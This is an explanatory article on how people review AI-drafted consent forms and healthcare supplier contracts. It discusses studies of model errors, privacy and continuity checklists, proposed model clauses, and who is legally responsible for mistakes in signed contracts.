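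FDA's answer, quoted in AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*, was that "you must review the AI generated documents". The quality unit must also approve them. But people who rely on a model to learn the rules can't check its work against those rules, and nobody at the firm seems to have known what was missing, so review by the same people might not have helped.

The letter doesn't show that the AI text harmed anyone, and the firm had more basic problems. According to ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, inspectors found insects, dirt and leaves in the manufacturing areas.

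### The surgical consent study

Hospitals have more experience with AI-written consent forms. In April 2023, Ali, Connolly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite the general surgical consent forms of 15 large US academic hospitals at the average American reading level while preserving their content and meaning (*Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, 2024). The median length fell from 651 words to 483, and the median reading level fell from that of a first-year college student to about eighth grade.

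Three physicians and a malpractice defence attorney then independently compared each old form with its new version. The physicians agreed that the content was comparable in all 15 pairs, and the attorney found that each new form was as legally sufficient as the old one.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write five forms from scratch, each for one procedure. The procedures ranged from removing an appendix to placing electrodes in the brain of a patient with Parkinson's disease. The three physicians gave every form 20 out of 20 on an existing scale for consent documents. Specialist surgeons then read the forms and changed no wording.

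This was a sensible process that involved several professions, separate reviews, and more care than many hospitals probably take. But it was a weak test of whether the forms were free of defects. All eight reviewers were also authors of the study and knew which version GPT-4 had written. One surgeon checked both the appendix form and the heart bypass form. None of the reviewers represented patients, and a lawyer who sues hospitals might have noticed different things from one who defends them.

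Ali and colleagues also didn't plant errors in the forms to test the reviewers, as researchers later did with doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The study therefore can't show whether the reviewers approved every form because the forms were good or because the reviewers were lenient. Even if the reviewers would have caught every defect, finding none in 15 forms is compatible with a true defect rate of up to about 18%.

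The perfect scores on the five new forms are weak evidence that the forms are accurate, because the scale mainly measures whether a form includes the right things, such as a description of the procedure, its benefits, the likelihood of its risks and the alternatives. A form that gives the wrong likelihood of a stroke might still earn the points for that item. The specialists' reading was the real check on accuracy, and apparently only one specialist read each form.

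Whether two texts are "comparable" also depends on how closely the reviewer looks. GPT-4 changed "respiratory failure" to "losing ability to breathe". The new phrase is much easier to understand, but respiratory failure means the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide, and many patients with it are still breathing. Some need a ventilator for weeks. A reviewer might reasonably accept the new phrase, but a patient might picture a brief emergency instead of a long stay in intensive care.

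### Did hospitals use the forms?

At least one hospital system, Lifespan, had GPT-4 simplify its surgical consent form and started using the result in September 2023. Lifespan is the largest hospital system in Rhode Island, and several of the researchers worked there. Lui (2024) reports in *Talk to Me* that about 40,000 patients a year sign the form.

OpenAI, which sells GPT-4, reports in its customer story *Lifespan* that legal and medical staff checked the draft and made one change, adding "sleep medicine" beside "anesthesia". The form went from three pages to one, but GPT-4 had cut only a quarter of the words, so much of the reduction probably came from the layout. Lifespan later used the same process for chemotherapy consent forms, where the risks vary more from drug to drug.

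*Using ChatGPT to Facilitate Truly Informed Medical Consent* (2024), a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by the dermatologist Fatima Mirza, reports that the malpractice attorneys who took part favoured plain language because juries often read the consent form, and one that people can understand may protect a hospital better. Mirza, who helped lead the project, thought that medicine wasn't ready for AI to write a separate form for each patient, and preferred central documents that experts had approved. That makes checking far more manageable, because a team can spend days on one form that 40,000 people will sign but couldn't give the same attention to 40,000 separate forms.

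Lifespan doesn't appear to have published a comparison of what patients understood before and after the change. Three years of use without a reported scandal is only mildly reassuring, because patients who misunderstand a risk seldom realize it.

### What later studies add

A South Korean study gives more reason for caution. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, had ChatGPT-4o simplify seven hospitals' consent forms for liver surgery. Liver specialists scored the old and new versions without being told which was which, though they could probably tell many apart by the simpler style. The average score fell from 2.29 to 1.92 for describing risks and from 2.21 to 1.71 for overall impression.

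With only seven forms, a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't rule out chance. Both declines were statistically significant in a more sensitive analysis that accounted for differences between hospitals and between raters.

ChatGPT mostly kept the list of possible complications, and the specialists identified no outright omissions. But in the form whose risk score fell most, it had often removed details about how severe a complication could be, what else it might lead to and how doctors would manage it. A reviewer who only checked that each complication was listed would have missed these changes.

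*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of this research. It covers 33 studies, of which ten concern consent documents and most of the rest concern chatbots that answer patients' questions. In five studies, researchers compared AI-written documents with the originals and found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or validity. But the ten consent studies tested between two and 20 documents each, so most could have detected only a large difference. Their measures also differed too much for Dababneh and colleagues to combine the results.

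Most of the ten studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are years out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to models in late 2026. The review's practical advice, which should stay useful for longer, is that hospitals should require a clinician to check and sign off AI-written material, record that check, and regularly audit the documents for accuracy and readability.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) looked at studies of AI-assisted consent documents and found none showing that the documents improved patients' understanding, decisions or safety. Some trials in the review found that patients who talked to a chatbot understood the risks of a procedure better, but those trials tested conversations rather than forms.

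The most useful evidence on how to check these texts came from a Beijing hospital in November 2026. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 70 patients with rheumatic diseases who had received drugs that act on specific parts of the immune system. For each patient, it compared a physician's consent text with one that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote from the same case information.

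Three rheumatologists scored all 140 texts without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. The AI texts scored higher, with a median of 60 points compared with 50 for the physicians' texts. They covered risks and benefits more fully, and the gap was widest for alternative treatments, where the AI texts had a median of 5 and the physicians' texts had a median of 1.

Two other physicians then compared every clinical statement with the patient's record, and a third settled their disagreements. Their results were quite different:

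| Problem found | AI texts | Physicians' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 27.1% | 0% |
| Inaccuracies | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Omissions | 8.6% | 20.0% |

Only the difference in invented facts was statistically significant. Most of the invented facts were plausible guesses about the patient that DeepSeek presented as true. For example, a draft might state that a patient has never had tuberculosis when the record doesn't mention it. That would be dangerous, because some of these drugs can reactivate the disease.

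The three rheumatologists had the case information and were scoring the texts' faithfulness to it, yet they gave the two sets almost the same marks on that criterion. People scoring a whole text seem to notice what it covers and how well it reads, and a single false sentence in a thorough document has little effect on the score. Finding that sentence reliably requires checking the text one sentence at a time.

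This study covered one hospital and used its own scoring scale, and Xie and colleagues didn't measure how long the tracing took. The risk that a model will invent facts about a patient is also lower when it simplifies a general form, as in the American study. But most contract drafts are more like the Beijing texts, because the model has to fill in the details of a particular deal. The same method would work for contracts, with the emails and schedules from the negotiations in place of the patient's record. Reviewers would send any unsupported detail back to the person who knows the answer. Xie and colleagues recommend that the model write "information not provided" when the record lacks a detail, so the reviewer can fill it in without first having to spot a guess.

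### Drafts of drug applications

The labels reviewers give their own findings can also obscure errors. Before a company first tests a drug in people, it must send the FDA an application that summarises its laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested a drafting tool on two old applications from the drug company Takeda. Some of the researchers worked for Takeda and the others for Weave, which makes the tool.

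The tool, which ran on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, processed 18,870 pages of reports for one application and drafted the summaries in 3.7 hours. For the other, it processed 11,425 pages and took 2.6 hours. Experienced writers estimated that each set would take a person about 100 hours, which is the basis for the reported saving of 97%. That figure covers only the first draft. The researchers didn't measure how long it took to correct, which a company would need to know to plan its staffing.

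One experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts. Correctness was above 89% in every section, but the toxicology summaries, which cover harmful effects, scored only 32% and 59% for completeness. The tool gave one onset time as 11 hours when it was 7, and elsewhere confused an increase with a decrease. About 35% of summaries lacked essential study design details, such as the number of animals in each group. The drafts were also three to five times as long as those of expert writers, so a reviewer had to search far more text to find omissions.

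Eser and colleagues concluded that the drafts weren't fit to submit but contained "no critical regulatory errors". The second conclusion is hard to accept. Before the test, they had defined a critical error as one likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, effectiveness or compliance. Their two examples were getting the "no observed adverse effect level" (the highest dose at which researchers saw no harm) wrong and leaving out the required analysis of the dose mixture, which confirms that the animals received as much of the drug as intended.

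The tool assigned no-harm doses to test-tube studies, where the term doesn't apply, and left out the dose analysis every time.

Companies use the no-harm dose to help choose the first dose for people. If the animals had received only half the intended amount, the supposedly safe dose would be twice as high as the evidence supports, and the missing analysis would reveal it. Eser and colleagues may have thought that these errors wouldn't have misled a regulator, but they don't explain that, and a reader who saw only the summary would read that the drafts had no critical errors. A safer procedure is to fix the list of critical errors in advance and count every match, then let a second person argue that a match was harmless.

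### A pump supplier that must report defects "promptly"

The invented hospital in England also rents 200 infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. An AI draft of the rental contract includes this clause:

> The Supplier shall promptly notify the Customer of any safety defects in the Pumps.

It is short and grammatical, and many signed contracts contain something similar. To see how it would work, suppose that on a Friday evening another hospital calls one of the supplier's support staff to report that a pump restarted at the previous patient's rate after a battery change. The new patient received 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.

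The lawyer notices that "promptly" has no deadline and that the clause doesn't say when time starts to run. The supplier could spend two weeks confirming the fault, then argue that it gave notice promptly once it knew there was a defect. The contract also doesn't define "safety defects", and its confidentiality clause might stop the supplier from passing on what the other hospital reported. She also wants to remove the worry that a warning could count as an admission of fault, since this may make a supplier hold back. The law separately requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the regulator, but nurses on a ward don't learn from that report what to do that night.

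The clinician, an intensive care doctor, starts with the patients attached to the pumps. An email to the purchasing department on Friday evening would go unread until Monday, so he needs a phone call to someone on duty. He also needs instructions from the supplier on how to keep using the pumps safely or how to replace them, because switching them off could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion. He objects to the word "defects" because it could leave out dangerous problems in pumps that meet their specification, such as a screen that shows the decimal point in 5.0 so faintly that a tired nurse reads 50.

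The safety engineer asks which pumps have the problem. If it affects only one software version, the hospital may be able to keep 150 of its 200 pumps in use, but only if the warning includes versions and serial numbers. She wants to hear about suspected faults because finding the cause can take months. The supplier also depends on its customers for information, so she thinks the hospital should have to report faults too, and keep the pump's internal log, which a routine restart might overwrite. She worries that a hurried software update could introduce a new fault, so she wants somebody at the hospital to approve it first.

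FDA's advice on quality agreements doesn't cover medical devices, but its questions about contacts, investigations, unexpected events and changes fit this clause well. With the three reviewers' points included, it might read:

> 1. A "Safety Event" is anything about a Pump, its software or its accessories that has harmed or could harm a patient, even if the cause has not been confirmed. It includes a wrong dose, a failed alarm and a display that could mislead a user.
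> 2. If a Safety Event at any hospital could cause death or serious injury, the Supplier must telephone the Customer's 24-hour safety number within four hours after any of the Supplier's staff or subcontractors first learns of it. For other Safety Events, the Supplier must email the Customer's safety officer within two working days.
> 3. The Supplier must state which models, serial numbers and software versions may be affected, when the problem occurs, and what staff should do with Pumps in use. If it does not yet know, it must say so and send an update at least every 24 hours until it does.
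> 4. The Customer must report Safety Events at its own sites to the Supplier within the same periods, and must preserve the Pump and its log for inspection.
> 5. The Supplier may install a correction only after the Customer's safety officer approves it in writing. If the officer refuses, the Customer must stop using the affected Pumps as soon as it can without endangering patients.
> 6. A report under this clause is not an admission of liability. Nothing in this contract prevents either party from warning patients, clinicians or a regulator.

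Under this version, the supplier has to call the hospital that same Friday night, even though it doesn't yet know why the pump restarted at the wrong rate.

The new clause requires the supplier to report every suspicion, which will cause false alarms, and ward staff who get too many may stop taking them seriously. The supplier will probably ask for more than four hours, or for the four hours to start only after a qualified engineer has looked at the report. The hospital could accept a short delay for this review if the contract limits how long a report can wait for an engineer. Someone still has to judge whether an event "could cause death or serious injury", so the parties might attach a list of examples, including a tenfold overdose.

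The reviewers must also check the new clause against the rest of the contract. Many contracts have a standard clause on notices, which might accept only letters to a registered office and treat them as received two working days after posting. If the draft has such a clause and nobody adds an exception, the supplier could argue that a letter posted on Friday night was enough.

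## What must reviewers check in clauses on data privacy and service continuity?

When an organisation lets a supplier handle personal data, privacy laws in Europe and the United States list terms that the contract must contain. A reviewer can therefore check much of the privacy wording in an AI draft against a fixed list. Few laws go into as much detail about keeping a service running, but the EU's rules for financial firms do, and a hospital can borrow them. Such lists help reviewers find missing terms, but are much less help when a draft contains every required term and the terms don't work together.

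### The European list

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a supplier that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. If the invented hospital in England pays a company to host its patient records, the hospital is the controller and the company is a processor. The UK kept a nearly identical version of these rules when it left the EU. The Health Research Authority's *Data Protection agreements and contracts*, guidance for health and care organisations in England, confirms that the two must have a written contract.

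Article 28(3) requires the contract to describe the processing and place eight duties on the supplier, lettered (a) to (h). In Narayanan and Singh's clause study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote "Provider may process user data as necessary." Suppose the hospital's draft contained only that sentence about privacy.

| What Article 28(3) requires | What the sentence provides |
|---|---|
| A description of the processing, its purpose and duration, the type of data, the people concerned, and the hospital's rights and obligations | Only "user data". The software's users are hospital staff, so the phrase may not even cover patients |
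| (a) The supplier acts only on the hospital's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad | The opposite: the supplier decides what is necessary |
| (b) Everyone who handles the data has a duty of confidentiality | Nothing |
| (c) The supplier takes the security measures that Article 32 requires | Nothing |
| (d) The supplier follows the rules on using other processors | Nothing |
| (e) The supplier helps the hospital answer requests from patients, such as for a copy of their data | Nothing |
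| (f) The supplier helps with security, breach reports and risk assessments | Nothing |
| (g) The supplier deletes or returns the data after the services end, as the hospital chooses | Nothing |
| (h) The supplier shows that it complies, and allows audits | Nothing |

The sentence fails every row, but most of these failures may be easy to fix. Many contracts put their data protection terms in a schedule at the back, and a good schedule would supply everything in the rows marked "Nothing". It wouldn't fix the failure in row (a), because the contract would then contain both a rule that the supplier needs instructions and a permission to act without them. Which one applies might depend on a clause that ranks the parts of the contract, and many such clauses put the main text above the schedules. A reviewer who found a complete schedule and ticked all eight duties would miss this conflict.

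The permission also matters because if a supplier breaks the rules by setting its own purposes for processing data, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing. The supplier is then directly responsible, but the hospital has still signed a contract that allowed the processing. A better sentence would be: "The Supplier may process Patient Data only to host, back up and support the Service, and only on the Customer's written instructions, as Schedule 3 describes."

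Another sentence from the clause study, "Provider may use submitted content to improve services", needs more thought because no statutory list determines which uses the hospital should accept. Improving services could mean counting how often a screen crashes or training a commercial model on patients' notes. Narayanan and Singh fault clauses of this kind for failing to separate analytics, training and commercial use. The hospital might accept the crash counts and refuse the rest.

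A reviewer also needs a checklist that fits the type of contract. Narayanan and Singh list a missing "lawful basis" (the legal ground for using the data) as a typical defect of privacy clauses. The hospital needs a lawful basis, but Article 28(3) doesn't require its contract with a processor to state one.

### The American list

Under the US federal health privacy rules, or HIPAA, a supplier that handles patient data for a hospital is usually a "business associate". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the contract terms in 45 CFR 164.504(e), part of HHS's *Uses and disclosures* (2018). HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) reduces them to ten. The contract must:

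- state which uses and disclosures of patient data it permits or requires
- forbid all others, unless the law requires them
- require safeguards, including those in the federal security rule for electronic data
- make the supplier report any use or disclosure that the contract doesn't allow, including breaches
- make the supplier provide data so that patients can see their records, correct them and learn who has received them
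- hold the supplier to the privacy rule when it carries out the hospital's own duties
- open the supplier's relevant books and records to HHS
- require the supplier to return or destroy the data at the end, if feasible
- bind subcontractors to the same restrictions
- let the hospital terminate if the supplier violates a material term

Gemini's sentence fails because it uses "as necessary" without specifying a purpose. The phrase is acceptable when the purpose is stated, as in the wording HHS offers for permitted uses, "as necessary to perform the services set forth in Service Agreement".

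The two lists overlap, but a contract can meet one and fail the other. The European rules require the hospital's authorisation before the supplier brings in another processor, while the American list only requires the subcontractor to accept the same restrictions. The European rules also require that the hospital have a right to audit the supplier, whereas the American list gives the right to inspect to the government. The American rule requires a right to terminate, which Article 28(3) doesn't.

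The American rule that a supplier must return or destroy data "if feasible" is easy to copy incompletely. If the supplier can't return or destroy some of the data, the contract must keep protecting them and limit their use to the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. An AI draft that stops at "if feasible" omits these protections for patients.

Doctors run into these differences. Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, analysed 46 requests for advice about AI that Canadian physicians sent their legal defence organisation between March 2023 and February 2025. Some physicians asked whether a note-taking tool that complied with HIPAA would also satisfy Canadian privacy law. Others asked whether their contracts had to settle who owned the data, where the supplier stored them, how long it kept them,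 who else could see them and who would pay after a breach. These are sensible questions, but neither list answers all of them. Both omit ownership and who pays, for example.

Both lists also leave out important numbers. HHS suggests that the parties may want a stricter deadline for reporting breaches, and Article 28(3)(f) requires only assistance. A European hospital generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator once it knows of a breach, and it needs time to find out which patients are affected. The contract should set a short deadline for the supplier to report a breach to the hospital, such as 24 hours, so that patients don't wait weeks for a warning.

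### How much human-written agreements vary

Agreements written by people also vary, which matters to a team that might prefer to start from one because it distrusts an AI draft. Swales, Gooden and Thaldar (2024), in *The anatomy of a data transfer agreement for health research*, compared 24 publicly available agreements and templates for sharing data. Only ten had a separate purpose clause, although another 13 gave information about the purpose elsewhere. Twelve explained in some detail how the transfer would work, and just two had an audit clause. Sixteen mentioned ownership, but only six clearly stated who owned the data, as distinct from intellectual property rights in them.

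These figures don't show that 22 of the 24 agreements were unlawful. Many such agreements are between two institutions that each decide how to use the data, and Article 28's audit requirement applies only when one party handles data for the other. But if a drafting tool used one of these documents as a model for a hosting contract, the draft would probably have no audit right.

The purpose clauses differed in substance as well. One agreement spent several paragraphs on the benefits of sharing information, such as fewer repeat tests and quicker care. Another limited the data to research on eating behaviour and asked the recipient to tick specific uses, such as training a model to detect when people eat. A reviewer who checked only that each agreement stated a purpose would pass both, but the recipient could justify almost any use of the data under the first.

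In *Toward ethical provenance tracking*, Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (2025) studied 29 agreements that give researchers access to genetic and related data. All 29 took substantially the same approach to passing data on, forbidding it by default, but their methods of monitoring use differed. When the researchers wrote 15 model clauses, they left the permitted uses to an annex for each institution to fill in, because a purpose clause is easier to write for one project than for all of them. A hospital could divide its own contracts in the same way, locking the standard text so that neither the AI nor a hurried manager changes it, and concentrating its reviewers on the annex.

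Thaldar also wrote one of the early studies of AI drafting in this field, *How effectively can ChatGPT-4 draft data transfer agreements for health research?* (2025). The study is now of historical interest because ChatGPT-4 is several generations behind the models lawyers use in late 2026.

### When a supplier cut off 40,000 patients' records

Privacy terms keep data from the wrong people, but doctors also need access to it. On 30 June 2013, the software company Business Computer Applications cut off Milwaukee Health Services, a community health centre in Wisconsin, from the electronic records of its 40,000 patients. The records included medications, allergies, immunisations and treatment plans, according to the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel's *Community health center battles for patients' records* (2013). Fierce Healthcare's *EMR vendor contract dispute leaves health center without access to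 patient records* reported that doctors could piece together medication lists and test results from pharmacies and other sources.

The centre had decided to switch suppliers. It had paid $3.1 million for a system that it said never fully worked. The company replied that the centre had lost access by letting its contract expire, and also owed it money (Fierce Healthcare's *EHR vendor freezes provider out of patient records* gives both accounts). According to Courthouse News Service, the centre's complaint said the company was demanding $285,000. The centre sued in mid-July, and Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) reported soon afterwards that the judge had refused an emergency order to restore access. The doctors were still locked out three weeks after the cut-off.

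According to the complaint, the records were on the centre's own servers, and the company had remotely disconnected the centre from them. A clause saying only that "the Customer owns all patient data" might therefore not have given doctors access to the records. The centre needed a right to keep using the software after expiry and a ban on disconnection during a dispute.

In a similar case a year later, CompuGroup Medical blocked the ten employees of a clinic in Presque Isle, Maine, from its records over a long-running billing dispute, according to Bangor Daily News' *Billing dispute leaves Presque Isle clinic without access to electronic data* (2014). The law firm Mintz Levin, commenting on a case of this kind, advised providers to make sure that a data "black-out" isn't a remedy the supplier can use. Billing companies quite often restrict access to billing records as leverage in a dispute,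 according to the law firm Pepper Hamilton's *Negotiation tactics to consider*, but restricting access to clinical records is far more dangerous.

US health officials stated in 2016 that a business associate may not block a provider's access to patient data to gain leverage in a payment dispute, so a supplier that tried this today would be in a weaker legal position. But a doctor treating a patient needs the record immediately, and a clear contract term is more likely than a lawsuit to secure access in time.

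### A list to borrow from the banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 lists what their contracts for technology services must contain, with extra terms where the service supports a critical or important function. DORA doesn't bind the hospital, but most of the terms in Article 30 suit a contract for a patient record system.

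| Subject | Every technology service contract | Extra terms for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A clear and complete description, with service levels | Precise targets that let the customer monitor performance and get failures corrected |
| Changes | Advance notice before the supplier moves the service or the data to another region or country | Notice of any development that might materially affect the service |
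| Subcontracting | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical functions, and on what conditions | No separate term |
| Incidents | Help at no extra cost, or at a price fixed in advance | Contingency plans that the supplier tests, and suitable security measures |
| Oversight | Cooperation with the customer's regulators, and terms on joining its security training | Access, inspection and audit rights, and cooperation with simulated attacks |
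| Ending the contract | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | An adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service |
| Data | Protection of the data, and their return in an easily accessible format after termination, insolvency or closure of the business | No separate term |

Article 30 contains no rule about suspension, which suppliers used against their customers in Milwaukee and Presque Isle. A contract could meet every requirement in the table and still let the supplier switch the service off 14 days after an unpaid invoice. For patient records, the hospital should allow suspension only to contain a security emergency, limit it to the affected part of the system, and keep a readable copy of the records available throughout.

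The list also uses words like "adequate" and "precise" without giving numbers, and a clause's effect depends heavily on its numbers. Suppose the draft promises that the hospital's hosted records will be available 99.9% of the time. Over a 30-day month (43,200 minutes), that allows about 43 minutes of downtime. If the supplier measures availability over a year (8,760 hours) instead, the promise allows almost nine hours, all of which could fall on one night. An eight-hour outage would far exceed the monthly allowance, reducing that month's availability to 98.9%, but would be within the yearly one.

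The reviewer must then check what the hospital would receive for a breach. Many contracts give a service credit, which is a discount on the next bill. On a monthly fee of £100,000, a 10% credit would be £10,000. If the draft makes credits the hospital's "sole remedy", the hospital can recover no more than that for cancelled operations and agency staff, and it may be unable to end the contract after repeated failures.

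Reviewers should check exclusions just as carefully. The Maryland Department of Health's *EHR contract guide* describes a two-day internet disruption that left some customers of a hosted record system with only intermittent access and led some practitioners to cancel a full day of visits. A supplier whose contract excludes "failures of third-party networks" could report perfect availability for those two days.

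Subcontracting clauses often create another exclusion unnoticed. One model in the clause study wrote "Provider may subcontract services at its discretion." The GDPR forbids this for personal data, requiring either specific permission for each subcontractor or general permission plus notice of changes and a chance to object. The supplier must also pass on the same data protection duties and remains fully liable if its subcontractor breaches them. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens after an objection, so the contract should. If a separate clause excuses the supplier for "events outside its control", the hospital should state that a failure by the supplier's own cloud company is not such an event.

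Even a good clause may not help if the supplier becomes insolvent. A supplier that has run out of money may stop paying its engineers and the company that runs its servers. The hospital could have a well-drafted right to 90 days of help and still end up as one more creditor. DORA requires financial firms to consider, before they sign, how insolvency law would affect them and what might delay the urgent recovery of their data. The useful protections work even if the supplier does nothing. For example, the hospital could receive a copy of its records every night, in a format it can read without the supplier's software, and have a direct agreement with the server company that lets it pay the bill and keep the system on.

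### Rewriting "Provider may modify services at any time"

In a contract for patient records, this sentence from the clause study would let the supplier drop the link to the hospital's laboratory, hide allergies behind an extra click or replace the export tool with one that produces only printed pages. The supplier could argue that none of these changes breached the contract, because it owed only the service it had most recently decided to provide.

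A ban on changes would be no better. A hosting company usually runs one version for all its customers, and has to repair security holes within hours. The rewritten clause should therefore separate changes by what they could do to patients and to the hospital:

> 1. A "Major Change" is a change that removes or weakens anything in Schedule 1, alters how the Service records or displays allergies, medicines or test results, or stops the Service exchanging data with another of the Customer's systems. The Supplier may make other changes without notice.
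> 2. The Supplier must give the Customer 90 days' written notice of a Major Change, together with a version that the Customer's staff can test.
> 3. The Customer may object within 45 days of the notice if it reasonably believes that the change would endanger patients or put the Customer in breach of the law. The Supplier must then keep the existing function available to the Customer for 12 months, and the Customer may end the contract without charge during those 12 months.
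> 4. The Supplier may install an urgent security fix without notice. It must tell the Customer the same day, and must promptly repair any disruption to patient care that the fix causes.
> 5. This clause does not allow the Supplier to change where it stores Patient Data, what it uses them for, or which subcontractors handle them.

Paragraph 3 specifies 12 months because a right to leave is of little use to the hospital without a replacement system. Choosing a new record system, moving the data and training the staff could easily take a year. The supplier will resist this paragraph most, since maintaining an old function for one customer is expensive. The hospital might settle for six months, or for a setting that preserves the function without a separate version of the software.

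The product description in Schedule 1 also matters. If the AI draft describes the product only as "a comprehensive patient record solution", the supplier can remove almost any feature without weakening anything listed in the schedule. A clinician has to list the functions that staff rely on, which could take an afternoon.

### Deletion after 30 days, help for 90

Suppose the same draft contains these two clauses, nine pages apart:

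> 18.4 The Supplier shall delete all Customer Data within 30 days after termination of this Agreement.
>
> 24.1 For 90 days after termination of this Agreement, the Supplier shall give the Customer reasonable assistance in moving to a replacement service.

The privacy officer and the head of IT each check the clause in their own field. The privacy officer is pleased with clause 18.4 because prompt deletion reduces the risk of a leak, and the head of IT is pleased with clause 24.1 because three months of help is generous.

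If the contract ends on 31 March, the supplier must delete the records by 30 April but must help the hospital move them until 29 June. The records will therefore be gone for at least the last 60 days of that help. "Within 30 days" sets only the latest date, so the supplier could lawfully delete everything on 1 April.

Suppose the hospital gets a copy in time and loads it into the new system. On 11 May a pharmacist notices that the new system shows patients' drug allergies but has lost the severity of their reactions. The supplier's engineers are available to explain the old format, as clause 24.1 promises, but the source data are gone. A court might well decide that the two clauses, read together, required the supplier to keep the records until the move was complete. The hospital would then receive damages, up to the liability cap, but would still not have the missing details.

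Clause 18.4 has another defect that the GDPR list does expose. Article 28(3)(g) lets the hospital choose between deletion and return, and the clause offers only deletion. The timing in the same article is helpful. Deletion or return comes "after the end of the provision of services relating to processing", which need not be the day the main contract ends. If the supplier still hosts the records to help with the move, it is still providing such a service. So the law doesn't force the conflict on the parties, and they can fix it by making both clauses run from the same event:

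> 1. The "Exit Period" starts when this Agreement ends for any reason and lasts 90 days. The Customer may extend it once by up to 90 days. The usual monthly fee applies throughout.
> 2. During the Exit Period the Supplier must keep the Service running and help the Customer move to a replacement. The clauses on data protection, security, service levels and liability continue to apply.
> 3. The Supplier must give the Customer a complete copy of the Customer Data, in the format in Schedule 4, within ten days after the Exit Period starts and again on its last day.
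> 4. The Supplier must not delete Customer Data during the Exit Period. It must delete all remaining copies between 30 and 45 days after the Exit Period ends, and confirm this in writing. If the Customer has by then reported an error in the final copy, the Supplier must correct it before deleting the data.

Paragraph 2 is easy to forget. Without it, the supplier might hold every patient's record for three months after the privacy and security duties had ended. Narayanan and Singh list missing survival terms, which keep certain duties in force after a contract ends, among the common faults of AI-drafted termination clauses.

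The supplier will reasonably object to "for any reason" if the hospital has stopped paying. A fair compromise might let the supplier ask for each month's fee in advance and leave disputed older bills to a court. The supplier may also say that it can't delete a single customer's data from its backup files, which expire on their own schedule. The hospital could allow a few extra weeks for those files, provided the supplier keeps them encrypted and uses them for nothing else.

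### When a checklist is enough

A checklist works well for checking whether a contract contains a given term. A trained assistant could compare a draft with the eight duties in Article 28(3), the ten American terms or the DORA table, and would probably find most omissions. The assistant should search the text and not just the headings. In the agreements that Swales and colleagues studied, someone who looked only for a clause called "Purpose" would have reported 14 omissions where there was at most one.

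People and software can also tick items that a draft doesn't satisfy. *Simplifying software compliance* tested AI tools on checking technical documents against a 65-item list. Asked whether a draft provided installation instructions, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that the draft covered the question well, then added that it didn't explicitly mention the instructions. That model is long out of date, but a tired person can make the same mistake. A simple remedy is to require the reviewer to paste the exact words that satisfy each item beside the tick. If a draft says only "Provider may process user data as necessary", the reviewer will find nothing to paste for the duty to allow audits.

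Reviewers need judgement to choose the list. The Health Research Authority distinguishes a contract with a processor from an agreement between organisations that each control the data, and a supplier that wants to train its own products on patient records may not fit neatly into either category. Reviewers also need judgement to decide whether a number is good enough. A 90-day exit period may be ample for a staff rota but reckless for the records of a whole hospital.

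To find conflicts between clauses, a reviewer can pick an event and write down, day by day, what each clause would require or allow. For hosted records, the events worth checking are a disputed invoice, a change the hospital can't accept, the supplier's insolvency and the end of the contract. For example, if an invoice is disputed, the payment clause might let the supplier suspend the service after 14 days, while the disputes clause gives senior managers 30 days to negotiate. The hospital could then lose access to its records about halfway through the negotiation period.

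## Who is responsible when review misses an error?

A party that signs a contract is normally bound by it, including any errors, whether a lawyer, a manager or a language model made them. It can try to recover its loss from someone who should have prevented the error, usually its lawyer. It could also sue the company that made the model, but no court seems to have decided such a claim over a contract yet.

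### What a signature does

In English law, a signature normally commits the signer to every term, including the ones they never read. In the classic case, L'Estrange v Graucob (1934), a café owner bought a cigarette machine that soon jammed. The order form she had signed excluded the seller's liability in small print, and she lost even though she hadn't read that clause. American courts generally start from the same rule.

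Responsibility for a contract does not depend on who composed the text. Lawyers have long built contracts from templates whose authors nobody remembers, and a model's draft has the same legal effect once the parties sign it. An organisation also cannot shift responsibility to the software. Air Canada tried to do this after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, takes a similar position in its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026). AI has no legal personality, so the solicitor who uses it remains accountable for the result.

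*Artificial Incompetence*, a student article in the *Southern California Law Review*, finds "no readily apparent answer" to whether the model, its designer or its user should be responsible for harm from an AI-drafted contract. The two parties to the contract are fairly clearly bound by what they signed, but it is harder to say who must reimburse the party that suffers a loss.

### Narrow ways out of a bad term

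Under Chartbrook v Persimmon (2009), an English court interpreting a contract may correct a mistake if something has clearly gone wrong with the wording and it is clear what the parties must have meant. The hospital's broken cross-reference, which lifts the liability cap for publicity instead of patient data, might qualify. But the supplier would stand to lose another £2.6 million if the court corrected it (the £3 million loss less the £400,000 cap), and would argue that the parties meant what they signed.

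The hospital could also ask the court for rectification, which changes the document to match what the parties had agreed. Suppose the hospital and the supplier settled on a four-hour restoration time by email, but the AI draft gave eight hours. The hospital would have to show that both sides still intended four hours when they signed. If only the hospital was mistaken, it would generally have to prove that the supplier noticed the error and kept quiet.

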